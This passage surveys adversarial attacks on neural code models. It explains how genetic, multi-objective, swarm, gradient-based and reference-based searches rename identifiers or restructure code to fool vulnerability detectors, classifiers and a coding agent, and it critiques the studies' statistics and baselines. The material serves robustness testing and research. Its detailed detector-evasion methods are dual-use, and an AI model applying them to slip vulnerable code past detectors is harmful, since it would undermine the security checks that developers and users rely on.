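The effect size does not show whether the difference could be due to luck, but a tester can use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for that. The test ranks all six results, adds up the ranks of the genetic runs, and calculates how often randomly dividing the same results into two groups of three would give a sum at least as extreme. Here 6 of the 20 possible divisions do, so p = 0.30. Even if all three genetic runs had beaten all three random ones, p would have been 2/20, or 0.10, so three runs of each can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten runs of each, p would be about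 0.00001 if every genetic run beat every random one.

Applis and colleagues report both p-values and effect sizes. Their effect size is 0.84 after one generation and 0.99 after fourteen, by which point genetic search almost always did better. However, the first row of their results pairs p < 0.01 with an effect size of 0.59. With ten runs on each side, that effect size would give a p of about 0.5. A p below 0.01 would require more than 100 results on each side, so the test probably compared something more numerous than runs, such as individuals or methods. Individuals from one run share ancestors, so the test should not count them as independent results.

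Marang reports p = 0.00195 for F1, the smallest value his test can give with ten pairs, so F1 fell in every run. But the test compares the score after genetic search with the score on unchanged programs, so it doesn't show whether random changes would have lowered F1 as much.

The effect size also does not measure how large the difference in scores is. If three genetic runs lowered the score by 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 points and three random runs lowered it by 4.8, 4.9 and 5.0, the effect size would be 1, although few testers would care about the difference. A report therefore also needs the scores, preferably at several budgets.

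### When random testing should do as well

Evolution has little to add when failures are common. If a random variant fools the model with probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent variants does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.05, 60 random queries have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, so a guided search could raise the success rate by at most five points. With q = 0.0001, 1,000 random queries have less than a 10 per cent chance, and guidance could make a large difference. The renaming attack that reached its target in about two generations with a short list of names was probably close to the first case.

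Random testing should also do about as well as evolutionary search when the fitness score is a poor measure of how close an individual is to a failure. *Evolutionary Generative Fuzzing for Differential Testing of the Kotlin Compiler* (Georgescu, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2024) provides an example from ordinary software. It generated Kotlin programs and looked for differences between the language's old and new compilers. Its genetic algorithms rewarded programs for being different from one another, and one version also took size into account. Neither goal measures how close a program is to exposing a bug. Genetic and random search found statistically equal numbers of bugs, but of different kinds, which is a reason to use both. Random search found cases where a compiler ran out of memory or could not decide which function a call referred to, while the genetic algorithms also found conflicts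 between functions with the same name.

A very small budget has a similar effect. The first generation of a genetic algorithm is usually random, so with a population of 64 and a budget of 100 queries, the first 64 queries are random testing and selection can influence only the last 36.

A guided search can do worse than random testing. If the first changes that lower the score lead away from the combination that would cause a failure, a small population may fill up with near-copies of a mediocre individual. Tournaments of four in a population of ten make this more likely, because the best individual takes part in about a third of the tournaments and wins each of them.

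### Random changes and evolution on transformers

Code2Vec's answers depend directly on paths through the syntax tree, so its weakness to added `if` statements may not carry over to a transformer that reads tokens. Applis used Lampion to test CodeBERT, a transformer, but made only random changes. CodeBERT's task was to write a short description of a Java or Python function. After one change, 29.7 per cent of the descriptions were different, rising to 49.3 per cent after five changes and 54.4 per cent after ten.

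Whether evolution could improve on random changes depends on what counts as a failure. If any difference in wording counts, random changes already succeed on about half of the functions, and a search that tried several random lists of changes for each function would probably succeed on more. But a reworded description can be just as good. Applis also measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap with a description written by a developer. Ten changes lowered it by only 1.2 points on average. Giving random names to existing and newly added variables lowered the score most, to 16.2, which Applis points out is below the 16.47 of RoBERTa, a similar network with no training on code. A search for large drops in BLEU would have more room to improve on random changes, and Lampion already provides the edits for it.

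Newer studies of transformers often compare evolution with something other than random testing. *HogVul*, the 2026 attack by Yang and colleagues, uses a swarm of candidates that share information as they search for ways to mislead vulnerability detectors. Its success rate was on average 26.05 per cent higher than the baseline methods'. But HogVul combines renaming with changes to syntax, while the earlier attacks, as Yang and colleagues describe them, make only one kind of change. Part of the gain may therefore come from the wider choice of edits. Comparing HogVul with random testing that uses the same edits would separate the effect of the search from the effect of the edits.

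Asgari and colleagues describe an experiment that did include random search, along with a genetic algorithm, a sampling method and reinforcement learning. The genetic algorithm searched for program text as different as possible from the original. None of the four methods used the tested model's output, so the experiment can compare ways of producing unusual code but cannot show whether using that output to guide the search helps.

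There is evidence that random edits are sometimes a weak test of current models. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), random renaming fooled detectors built on large language models in only 7 to 30 per cent of cases, which leaves room for a guided search to find many more failures.

Budgets and repeated runs become harder to manage when the tested system is an agent, a language model that reads files and runs tools over many steps. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its coding agent Codex on programs altered by behaviour-preserving changes. It used six changes that had already proved especially effective against this agent, with no evolutionary search, and gave the agent between 1 and 8 dollars to spend on each task. More money helped slightly, but even with four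 times the original budget, the agent did worse on altered programs than on unaltered ones. The study also averaged success over up to nine repeats, since an agent can solve a task once and fail the next time.

An evolutionary search against such an agent would be expensive. At 2 dollars per run, ten generations of 64 individuals, the minimum that ALERT allows, would cost 1,280 dollars for a single program. One run gives only a success or a failure, which is a poor guide for selection. Averaging nine runs per individual would give a more graded score but raise the cost to 11,520 dollars. For the same money, a tester could try 5,760 random variants once each, or run a few promising ones many times.

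## Searching for several goals at once

A tester usually wants an altered program to change the model's answer with few edits and still look natural. Fewer edits make it easier to work out which one caused the failure, and natural-looking code is more likely to resemble the code the model will be used on. These goals conflict. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) ran five attacks on three transformers, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. Attacks with a high success rate tended to take longer and produce less natural code, and none of the five did well on all three of success, efficiency and quality.

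### Why a weighted score can mislead

The simplest way to combine goals is a weighted sum, the approach that stalled for Applis and colleagues. It can also fail in another way. Take four altered versions of a vulnerable function, where confidence is the classifier's probability for the correct label:

| Program | Edits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.85 |
| B | 3 | 0.48 |
| C | 4 | 0.55 |
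| D | 5 | 0.05 |

The answer changes at a confidence of 0.5 or less, so B and D fool the classifier. B needs fewer edits, and many testers would prefer it. Now let the search minimise

confidence + w × edits,

where w is the amount of confidence that one edit is worth. B scores better than A only if w is below 0.185, and better than D only if w is above 0.215. No weight meets both conditions. Any w below 0.2 selects D and any w above 0.2 selects A, so a tester could try every possible weight and never get B.

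The right weight also depends on the units, since confidence ranges from 0 to 1 while there can be dozens of edits. In *The Weights can be Harmful*, Chen and Li (2022) compared four ways of putting goals on a common scale in software engineering problems and found that none was best in every case.

### Pareto dominance

A Pareto search needs no weights because it compares programs one goal at a time. If lower values are better on every goal, program x dominates program y when

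fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every goal i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one goal j.

B dominates C because it has fewer edits and lower confidence. A and B do not dominate each other, since A has fewer edits and B has lower confidence. The same holds for A and D, and for B and D, so A, B and D are the non-dominated programs. The Pareto set consists of all programs that no other possible program dominates, and a search can only approximate it.

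No program can dominate the original function, because it has zero edits, even though it does not fool the model. A search may therefore keep many nearly unchanged programs like A, which is a drawback for testing. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023), a study of image classifiers, points out that an attacker can adapt the dominance relation to their preferences. For code, a tester could rank every program that changes the model's answer above every program that does not, and apply ordinary dominance within each group.

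Each additional goal also makes dominance rarer. If C looked more natural than B, B would no longer dominate C once naturalness was a goal. With many goals, almost every program is non-dominated, so there is little basis for selecting among them.

### How NSGA-II selects programs

NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, is arguably the most common Pareto method in search-based software engineering, according to Chen and Li. Like other genetic algorithms, it uses crossover and mutation, but it compares candidates by two rankings instead of a single fitness number.

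The first comes from non-dominated sorting. The algorithm pools parents and children and puts all the non-dominated programs in front 1. It then puts the programs that are non-dominated among the rest in front 2, and continues until every program has a front. In the example, A, B and D form front 1 and C forms front 2.

The next generation takes whole fronts in order until one no longer fits. To choose within that front, NSGA-II measures how isolated each program is. It sorts the front by each goal in turn and gives the programs at either end an infinite crowding distance, so that they survive. For every other program the distance is

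Σₖ (gap between its two neighbours on goal k) / (range of goal k in the front).

Suppose a fifth program, E, has 4 edits and a confidence of 0.40. It joins front 1, which now contains A, B, E and D. B's neighbours are A and E, so its crowding distance is 3/4 + 0.45/0.80, or about 1.31. E's neighbours are B and D, so its distance is 2/4 + 0.43/0.80, or about 1.04. If the next generation has room for only three programs, the search keeps A, B and D and drops E, which has the smallest crowding distance. The search also uses both rankings in tournaments between possible parents. The program in the lower-numbered front wins, and a larger crowding distance breaks a tie.

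Keeping a spread of programs can help even a tester who knows exactly which weights to use. In Chen and Li's example of five candidates, the one with the worst weighted score is closest to the best possible solution. A weighted search would probably discard it, while a Pareto search would keep it.

They also ran 604 comparisons on 38 systems and projects, using the same weights to judge the final results of both kinds of search. With a sufficient budget, Pareto search did significantly better in up to 77 per cent of cases. Weighted search reached a given level of quality with fewer resources. None of this work involved testing neural networks, but weighted search may have the advantage when a tester pays for every query.

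### Renaming with three goals

*Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents MOAA, a renaming attack built on NSGA-II. Each individual is a version of the original code with some identifiers renamed. An importance score guides mutation towards influential identifiers, and CodeT5, a transformer that can read and write code, proposes new names based on the context.

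MOAA minimises three quantities. The first is the adversarial loss, which for a classifier seems to be its confidence in the correct label. The second is called semantic similarity, but it works as a distance in meaning because lower values are better. The third is the share of tokens changed.

The experiments covered CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on ten datasets. The tasks were defect detection, clone detection, authorship attribution, translation between Java and C#, and writing short descriptions of code. The baselines were MHM, ALERT's greedy stage and full ALERT. These are the results for the three classification tasks, with ALERT's figure first and MOAA's second:

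| Task and model | Success rate (%) | Tokens changed (%) | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 51.6 / 52.6 | 9.7 / 10.3 | 644 / 648 |
| Defects, GraphCodeBERT | 70.5 / 92.7 | 8.9 / 7.8 | 601 / 145 |
| Defects, CodeT5 | 63.0 / 75.5 | 9.3 / 9.2 | 468 / 111 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 28.9 / 27.5 | 8.3 / 9.9 | 2,157 / 887 |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 7.8 / 25.5 | 11.4 / 10.3 | 1,128 / 1,464 |
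| Clones, CodeT5 | 21.5 / 20.6 | 8.6 / 9.1 | 873 / 590 |
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 41.7 / 55.7 | 9.1 / 5.0 | 2,293 / 380 |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 34.0 / 73.5 | 10.7 / 4.5 | 721 / 503 |
| Authorship, CodeT5 | 77.3 / 93.5 | 8.5 / 4.1 | 383 / 411 |

MOAA had the highest success rate in 28 of the 30 combinations of dataset and model, and it needed fewer queries than ALERT in 17. Its edits were not always smaller than ALERT's. On C#-to-Java translation, MOAA changed over 50% more tokens.

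Authorship attribution was the only task in which MOAA improved on ALERT in success rate, edit size and distance in meaning for all three models. The goals also conflict least in this task. Zhou and colleagues measured the correlations between the three quantities, and two of the three correlations were negative in every experiment. The negative correlations ranged from −0.35 to −0.77 for defect detection, but only from −0.07 to −0.28 for authorship attribution. A search can more easily improve all the goals at once when improving one does little harm to the others.

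The largest gain in success rate in the table, from 34.0 to 73.5 per cent, is partly due to a weak baseline. ALERT did much better in its developers' own experiment on that model and task, so the size of MOAA's lead may not carry over to other fine-tuned classifiers.

The query counts also omit some of the queries. They include only successful attacks and stop at the first adversarial example, but MOAA is meant to produce a varied set of them, so a tester who wants the whole set has to run the rest of the search. The definition of the success rate is ambiguous too. The rate is the number of successful examples divided by the number of all examples an algorithm generated, which may differ from the share of functions for which it found a successful example.

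### A swarm that edits names and structure

HogVul, a 2026 attack by Yang, He and colleagues, combines renaming with changes to syntax. Its only goal is to lower a vulnerability detector's confidence in the correct label.

For renaming, HogVul uses particle swarm optimization, an algorithm from 1995. Its individuals are called particles, and each one here is a list of variable names. A particle remembers the best list it has found so far, L, and all particles share the best list that any of them has found, G. If X is the particle's current list and V its velocity, the new velocity is

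V′ = ωV + c₁(L − X) + c₂(G − X).

The first term keeps the particle moving as before, the second pulls it towards its own best result, and the third pulls it towards the swarm's best result. Over 20 iterations, ω falls from 1.5 to 0.6, c₁ falls from 1.3 to 0.6, and c₂ rises from 0.6 to 1.3. The particles therefore explore separately at first and later gather around the swarm's best result.

Because names are not numbers, the new velocity V′ only sets the probability of changing each name, 1 / (1 + e^−V′). Suppose the difference between two names is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A particle currently uses its own best name for a variable, `read_bytes`, but the swarm's best list has `total_read`. Halfway through the run, ω is 1.05 and c₁ and c₂ are 0.95. If the old velocity for this variable was 0.2, the new one is 1.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.16, and the probability of a change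 is about 76 per cent.

Swarm search, like genetic search, works on a population, uses random choices and needs only a score for each candidate. But it keeps the same particles and moves them, whereas a genetic algorithm creates children and discards weak individuals. HogVul also uses one genetic operation, mutating particles at random with a probability of 0.1.

The structural edits include turning `for` loops into `while` loops and `switch` statements into chains of `if`. HogVul chooses common structures more often, gives extra weight to control flow, and hides tokens to find where the detector is most sensitive. If one kind of edit brings no improvement for two iterations, the search switches to the other and continues from the best program so far.

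A longer list of edits creates more chances for an error. For example, HogVul's template for converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop puts the increment at the end of the loop body. A `continue` statement in the body can skip the increment and make the loop run forever, so a tool that uses this template has to handle loops containing `continue` separately.

Yang, He and colleagues tested CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on three collections of C and C++ functions and averaged the results of ten runs. Their baselines were ALERT and DIP, the attack that inserts unused code. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the three models. The "either" column is a calculated estimate of how often at least one baseline would succeed if their successes were independent.

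| Dataset | ALERT | DIP | Either | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 79.6 | 54.1 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| DiverseVul | 50.3 | 67.3 | 83.4 | 86.3 |
| BigVul | 53.4 | 65.3 | 84.0 | 83.4 |

HogVul also succeeded in 90 to 96 per cent of cases on functions from OpenSSL and NGINX, two projects outside these collections.

### Better search or more edits

The "either" column suggests that a tester could get most of HogVul's advantage by running the two older attacks one after the other. The estimate is probably too high, because both attacks are likely to succeed on a function close to the decision boundary. Even so, it shows how much a second kind of edit could add without a better search.

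HogVul's ablations, which remove parts of the method, test the initial renaming, the swarm renaming and the structural edits separately and in combination. The full method had the highest success rate, so the parts complement each other. But none of the seven versions combines both kinds of edit with random search, so the ablations do not settle the question.

Yang, He and colleagues compare the swarm with a genetic algorithm, greedy search and MHM by plotting the search paths and measuring the diversity of the final population, but they do not compare success rates. The swarm ended with the least diversity, which they interpret as a sign that it concentrated effectively on promising programs. However, low diversity shows only that the particles became similar, which would also happen if the population were stuck on a mediocre solution.

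The query counts give a better indication. With a budget of 30,000 queries on Devign, HogVul processed 436 functions and fooled the detector on 88.18 per cent of them, while ALERT processed 76 functions and succeeded on 66.05 per cent. HogVul clearly needed fewer queries per success. However, its swarm has 20 particles and runs for up to 20 iterations, so a complete run takes about 400 queries. If the 52 or so failed runs used that many, only about 9,400 queries remain for some 384 successes, or roughly 24 each, barely more than the 20 needed to score the initial swarm. In that case, the choice of starting names would explain many of the successes, and the velocity rule would have had few iterations in which to affect the result.

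HogVul's lead also shrinks against stronger baselines. SLODA, a 2025 attack that edits whole statements, succeeded in 91.52 per cent of cases on CodeBERT, against 87.79 per cent for HogVul in the same comparison. On GraphCodeBERT, HogVul succeeded in 91.60 per cent of cases and SLODA in 89.11 per cent. Their averages over the two models are almost equal.

The same doubt applies to MOAA, because its candidate names come from CodeT5 and differ from ALERT's. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a C function that adds an element to a queue. MHM and the greedy search each changed several names without fooling CodeBERT, and ALERT also failed. MOAA succeeded by changing only `queue` to `p_list`. A greedy search tries every candidate name for its first variable, and `queue` is first on the published list of greedy changes. If that list follows the order of the search, `p_list` cannot have been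 among the greedy search's candidates. In that case, MOAA succeeded because it had a better list of names, since even the simplest search would have found a single replacement on its list.

Their ablation supports the same conclusion. Removing either the importance score or the CodeT5 names lowered the success rate and raised the number of queries. Comparing ALERT with the variant that uses plain NSGA-II and ALERT's names would come closest to isolating the effect of the search, but Zhou and colleagues compare that variant only with the other versions of MOAA. They also have no version that uses CodeT5's names but minimises confidence alone, so the experiments don't show whether pursuing three goals helped to find failures.

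The evidence for both attacks therefore makes a stronger case for better and more varied edits than for a particular search algorithm. Testers can also combine the two approaches. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a multi-objective method that changes both identifiers and structure to create training examples for a detector of AI-written code.

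### Choosing and reporting one program

The tester still has to choose a program from the Pareto set, and should set the rule for choosing before the search begins. Otherwise, the tester can pick whichever program makes the method look best. When the goal is to find the cause of a failure, a sensible rule is to keep only programs that change the model's answer, take the one with the fewest edits, and use naturalness to break ties. In the first example, this rule selects B.

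General formulas for choosing a compromise may pick a different candidate. *OASIS* (2026), a study of attacks on text classifiers, uses NSGA-II to evolve sequences of attacks with a high success rate and small changes to the text. It then applies TOPSIS, which favours candidates close to an imaginary ideal and far from an imaginary worst case. With equal weights and its usual scaling, TOPSIS would choose D from A, B and D, although D needs five edits. TOPSIS requires the weights that the Pareto search avoided, but only at the final step, when the tester can see the alternatives and easily change the weights.

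The figures in a report should all describe the same program. Zhou and colleagues note that averages over MOAA's sets include extreme programs, and show that the lowest value for each goal in a set beats the baselines. But those values can come from three different programs. The set A, B and D has a lowest edit count of 1 and a lowest confidence of 0.05, yet no program in it has both. For their study of naturalness, however, they picked one program at random from each set, which is a fairer comparison with baselines that return a single result.

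A tester can compare a Pareto search with an ordinary one by fixing a limit, such as 10 per cent of tokens changed, and counting the functions on which each method fools the model within that limit. Repeating the count at several limits shows the trade-off without assigning weights to the goals. The tester should also report the size of the final set and the number of queries used in the whole search, including failed runs.

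Naturalness needs a separate check because a search can only optimise a stand-in for it, such as a distance between vectors. Human judges mostly found ALERT's names natural, but in *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025), GPT-4 often rated examples from ALERT and three other attacks as unnatural. A language model's rating is also a stand-in for a developer's, so a tester who claims that a program would pass code review should show it to reviewers.

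## Comparison with gradient-based and other guided methods

An evolutionary search evaluates each new name by running the model on it. A tester who has the model's weights can instead estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary from a single gradient calculation. Several black-box methods are also designed to use fewer queries by choosing candidates more carefully than random mutation does.

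### How a gradient ranks replacements

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a classifier this is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. To make the network answer wrongly, a tester keeps the weights fixed and looks for a change to the input that raises the loss.

Let e be the vector that the network looks up for the current token, e′ the vector for a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e. If the step from e to e′ is small, the loss rises by about

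(e′ − e) · g.

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that g = (2, −1) and that two candidate names differ from the current one by (0.3, −0.2) and (0.5, 0.6). Their scores are

2 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.8 and 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.6 = 0.4.

The first name ranks higher, although the second is further from the current one. If p started at 0.90, a rise of 0.8 in the loss would lower it to 0.40 and change the answer, while a rise of 0.4 would lower it only to 0.60.

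Renaming a variable changes all its occurrences, so the tester adds up the gradients at every occurrence. One multiplication of this sum by the network's table of token vectors then scores the whole vocabulary. The backward pass that computes the gradients takes about twice as long as a forward pass. Trying every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would instead take 50,000 queries.

The tester still has to run the model on the best candidates, because the scores can be wrong. The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly, which may not hold over a jump as large as replacing a name. Suppose the loss curves upwards, and each true rise is the predicted rise plus twice the squared length of the step. The squared lengths are 0.13 and 0.61, so the true rises are 1.06 and 1.62, and the second name becomes the better choice.

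Gradient-based methods also have trouble with names that split into several tokens. Replacing `i` with `index2dict`, for example, makes the token sequence longer. The gradient at `i` estimates the effect of putting a different vector in the same position, so it can't be used to score a longer sequence. A tester can restrict the search to names with the same number of tokens, but this excludes many others.

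Some attacks move the vector e along the gradient and then find the nearest token, instead of scoring real tokens. In the example, a step of 0.05 times g gives the point (0.1, −0.05) relative to the current name. That point is closer to the current name than to either candidate, so the name stays the same. A longer step may end up nearest to an operator or a keyword.

Saletta and Ferretti's objection to gradients applies to this last procedure, but not to using the gradient to rank a list of valid names.

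### DAMP: choosing a new name

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) introduced a method of this kind, Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP). DAMP represents a variable's name as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the name's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of name vectors gives e. The gradient with respect to the list has an entry equal to e′ · g for each name in the vocabulary. Since e · g is the same for every candidate, ranking names by these entries gives the same order as ranking them by (e′ − e) · g.

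DAMP renames the variable to the top-ranked name and runs the model. If the prediction hasn't changed as desired, it computes a new gradient at the new name and tries again. It can also search from several top-ranked names at once. An attack can aim for any wrong prediction by raising the loss for the correct label, or for a particular one by lowering the loss for the label the attacker wants. In one example, Code2Vec predicted the name `sort` for a sorting method with a probability of 98.54 per cent. Renaming the parameter `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with a probability of 99.97 per cent.

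Yefet and colleagues tested Code2Vec and two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which pass information along the links of a graph built from the program. None of the three is a transformer. The graph networks had to choose the right variable for a blank from two to five candidates, and DAMP renamed some other variable. For comparison, Yefet and colleagues chose names or characters at random, with the same number of trials. These are the success rates in per cent when any wrong answer counted:

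| Model and edit | Random choice | DAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec, renaming | 65.9 | 94.0 |
| Code2Vec, adding an unused variable | 45.1 | 78.2 |
| GGNN, renaming | 3.8 | 42.0 |
| GNN-FiLM, renaming | 4.4 | 16.5 |

DAMP needs more computing than random choice for the same number of trials, because it also has to calculate gradients. On Code2Vec it followed two names for two steps, which allows six trials and needs three gradients, so it used about twice as much computing as random choice. If all methods were equally fragile, doubling the random trials would raise the random result from 65.9 to about 88 per cent. Some methods are harder to attack than others, so the real figure would be lower, but part of DAMP's lead on Code2Vec would probably disappear. DAMP would keep its lead on GGNN, where random choice would reach only about 11 per cent even with three times as many trials.

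Simple counting sometimes guided an attack better than gradients did. For attacks that aimed to make Code2Vec give a particular wrong answer, Yefet and colleagues also tried using counts to pick the variable name most exclusively associated with that answer in the training data. This method beat the gradient-based DAMP for four of ten targets when renaming a variable, and for two of ten when adding one.

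The graph networks process names character by character, so DAMP could build any string. It made GGNN predict the wrong field in one C# method by renaming `destination` in another method to `scsqbhj`. A developer would notice such a name, but a tester could avoid such names by ranking only those that developers use.

A tester without the model's weights could train a substitute model on the original's outputs and compute gradients on the substitute. The resulting examples would also have to work on the original. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that examples transferred between models such as GNN-FiLM and GGNN that were trained on the same data.

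### Choosing the place as well as the name

DAMP changes one variable, and the choice of variable can decide whether the attack works. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, used gradients to choose both the places to change and the new tokens. Four of their six kinds of edit replace a token, such as a variable's name, and the other two insert a statement, such as a `print` with an arbitrary string. A short function in their paper computes `b = 0` and `r = b + 5`. Replacing `b` with `world` and inserting `print("set")` changed the predicted function name from `foo` to `delete`.

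Let P be the original tokens. A list z has a 1 at each place the attack changes and a 0 elsewhere, and u holds the proposed new token for every place. The altered program is

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u,

with at most k ones in z. No gradient exists for a choice between 0 and 1, so Srikant and colleagues let the entries take any value in between. They follow the gradient, move the result back into the permitted range after each step, and finally treat the entries as probabilities from which to draw a real program. One version adjusts z and u together. Another alternates, adjusting z while u stays fixed and then the reverse.

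They also found that the loss changed sharply between nearby points, which makes the gradient at any one point a poor guide. To address this, they used randomised smoothing, which averages the loss over ten small random displacements.

The tested model was a SEQ2SEQ network, an encoder-decoder design older than the transformer, which predicts a function's name as a sequence of tokens. The baseline, an earlier attack, picks places at random and uses a gradient to choose only the tokens. On 2,800 Python functions that the model had named correctly, the attacks turned this percentage of the output tokens wrong:

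| Method | One place | Five places |
|---|---|---|
| Places and tokens at random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Places at random, tokens by gradient | 19.87 | 37.50 |
| Both by gradient, together | 23.32 | 41.95 |
| Both by gradient, alternating | 23.16 | 43.53 |
| Alternating, with smoothing | 30.25 | 51.68 |

Using gradients to choose the places added three to six points, and smoothing the alternating version added another seven or eight. These rates count tokens in the predicted name, so they aren't comparable to rates that count whole programs.

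Surprisingly, changing five places at random in each of 2,800 functions apparently never altered an output token, although random renaming fooled Code2Vec on most methods. Srikant and colleagues conclude that random changes have little effect. They don't say how many random versions of each function they tried, and their own attack computes many gradients per function. A random search with the same computing time would have been a better test of how much the gradients helped.

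### Gradients against evolution on the same model

DAMP and Srikant and colleagues' attack show that gradients can guide discrete changes to code when a tester has the model's weights. Neither was tested on a transformer. Transformers such as CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 are harder to attack this way because they split names into several tokens, whereas Code2Vec has one vector for each name. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) states instead that DAMP can't attack these three models because it works only on models with one-hot encoding. However, these transformers look up their token vectors in a table, and Yefet and colleagues point out that looking up a row is the same operation as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector.

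Tian and colleagues themselves ran a gradient-guided attack on all three transformers. CARROT, published in 2022, renames identifiers and inserts unused code. It improves one program step by step, using both gradients and changes in the model's output. Their other baseline was ALERT, the renaming attack that combines greedy search with a genetic algorithm. Their own method, CODA, takes its edits from other programs. These are the success rates in per cent for two of the transformers:

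| Model and task | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 33.72 | 53.62 | 89.58 |
| CodeBERT, clones | 20.78 | 27.79 | 44.65 |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 44.44 | 35.78 | 79.05 |
| CodeBERT, program function | 44.15 | 10.04 | 56.74 |
| CodeBERT, defect type | 71.59 | 65.15 | 95.18 |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 37.40 | 76.95 | 94.72 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 3.50 | 7.96 | 27.37 |
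| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 31.68 | 61.47 | 92.00 |
| GraphCodeBERT, program function | 42.76 | 11.22 | 57.44 |
| GraphCodeBERT, defect type | 79.08 | 75.87 | 96.58 |

CARROT and ALERT each win five of the ten cases, but this is weak evidence about whether gradients or evolution work better, because the tools also differ in the edits they allow. CARROT may insert unused code and choose names that don't suit the surrounding code, and ALERT may do neither. In Tian and colleagues' study, four programmers rated the naturalness of ALERT's examples at about 4.5 out of 5 on average and CARROT's at 2.94. CARROT originally supported only C and C++, so Tian and colleagues had to extend it to the Java and Python tasks.

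Six of the ALERT figures also have a doubtful origin. These figures, for vulnerabilities, clones and authorship, match Yang and colleagues' published rates to two decimal places, although Tian and colleagues say they averaged ten runs of every experiment. The rate of 35.78 per cent is 39 out of the 109 files that Yang and colleagues' classifier classified correctly. Tian and colleagues' classifier, with an accuracy of 90.35 per cent, would have classified about 119 correctly. Tian and colleagues probably copied the six figures, in which case CARROT and ALERT were tested on different classifiers. CARROT is ahead in all four other rows, but its wider choice of edits could explain that.

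For CodeT5, the published rates for program function and defect type are identical and inconsistent with the averages below them. If one row is correct, the other should be about 13.5, 6.2 and 38.6 per cent.

Over all 15 combinations of task and model, CARROT took 291 hours and ALERT 375. CARROT therefore took about 78 per cent as long as ALERT, although the published percentages imply that it made only roughly 40 to 60 per cent as many model calls. The time spent calculating gradients may account for some of the difference.

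None of these results is a sound comparison of gradient and evolutionary search on the same code model. Du and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their broad study, reasoning that testers often lack the weights and that such attacks tend to suit only one model. Asgari and colleagues list a comparison on shared benchmarks as future work. A sound comparison would need the same transformer, the same list of permitted names and places, and a common measure of effort, such as computing time, because query counts leave out the work of computing gradients.

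Asgari and colleagues also propose using gradients to start a genetic search. For example, a gradient could narrow 50,000 possible tokens to the 60 most promising for each variable, and the genetic algorithm could then search for combinations among them.

### CODA: borrowing edits from other programs

CODA takes its edits from reference programs and uses neither gradients nor a population. It assumes that the model is most likely to switch to its second most probable label for the program under attack. It therefore draws up to 256 training programs with that label, discards any that the model misclassifies, and keeps the 64 most similar to the program under attack as references.

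CODA first changes the program's structure, using 20 rules such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops. The references determine how often it applies each rule. If they contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, CODA converts each `for` loop in the attacked program with a probability of 30/40. It makes 64 versions this way and keeps the one most similar to the references. Then it renames identifiers, taking new names from the references and starting with those closest in meaning to the old ones. It runs the model after each renaming and stops when the answer changes.

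In Tian and colleagues' example, CodeBERT correctly classifies a C function as a sorting program with a probability of 96.52 per cent. CODA then changes the function to use `while` loops and the names `t` and `len`, as in a reference program that checks for palindromes. After these changes, CodeBERT classifies the function as a palindrome program with a probability of 90.88 per cent.

CODA took 197 hours for all 15 combinations, a little over half of ALERT's time, and made 70 to 79 per cent fewer model calls than ALERT, depending on the model. It makes fewer calls because it doesn't measure how much each edit lowers the model's confidence. Unlike ALERT, though, it needs a large set of labelled programs, preferably the model's own training data.

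The permitted changes differ as well, since ALERT never alters structure. Tian and colleagues therefore also tested CODA with renaming alone. Its average success rates over the five tasks were:

| Version | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 38.48% | 46.69% | 40.99% |
| CODA, renaming only | 62.73% | 62.41% | 50.74% |
| CODA, references chosen at random | 30.83% | 29.49% | 26.75% |
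| Full CODA | 73.04% | 73.62% | 70.96% |

CODA still beat ALERT when limited to renaming, but the full method did worse than ALERT when its reference programs were chosen at random. Most of CODA's advantage depends on taking edits from similar programs with the right label. An evolutionary search could draw its names from the same programs, but nobody has tested whether it would then do better than CODA's fixed order of edits.

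Duan, Lin and colleagues later reran several attacks, each with its default settings, in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026). CODA again used fewer queries than ALERT on clone detection. But on vulnerability detection, CODA used the most queries and time of the methods tested and ALERT used the least, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found.

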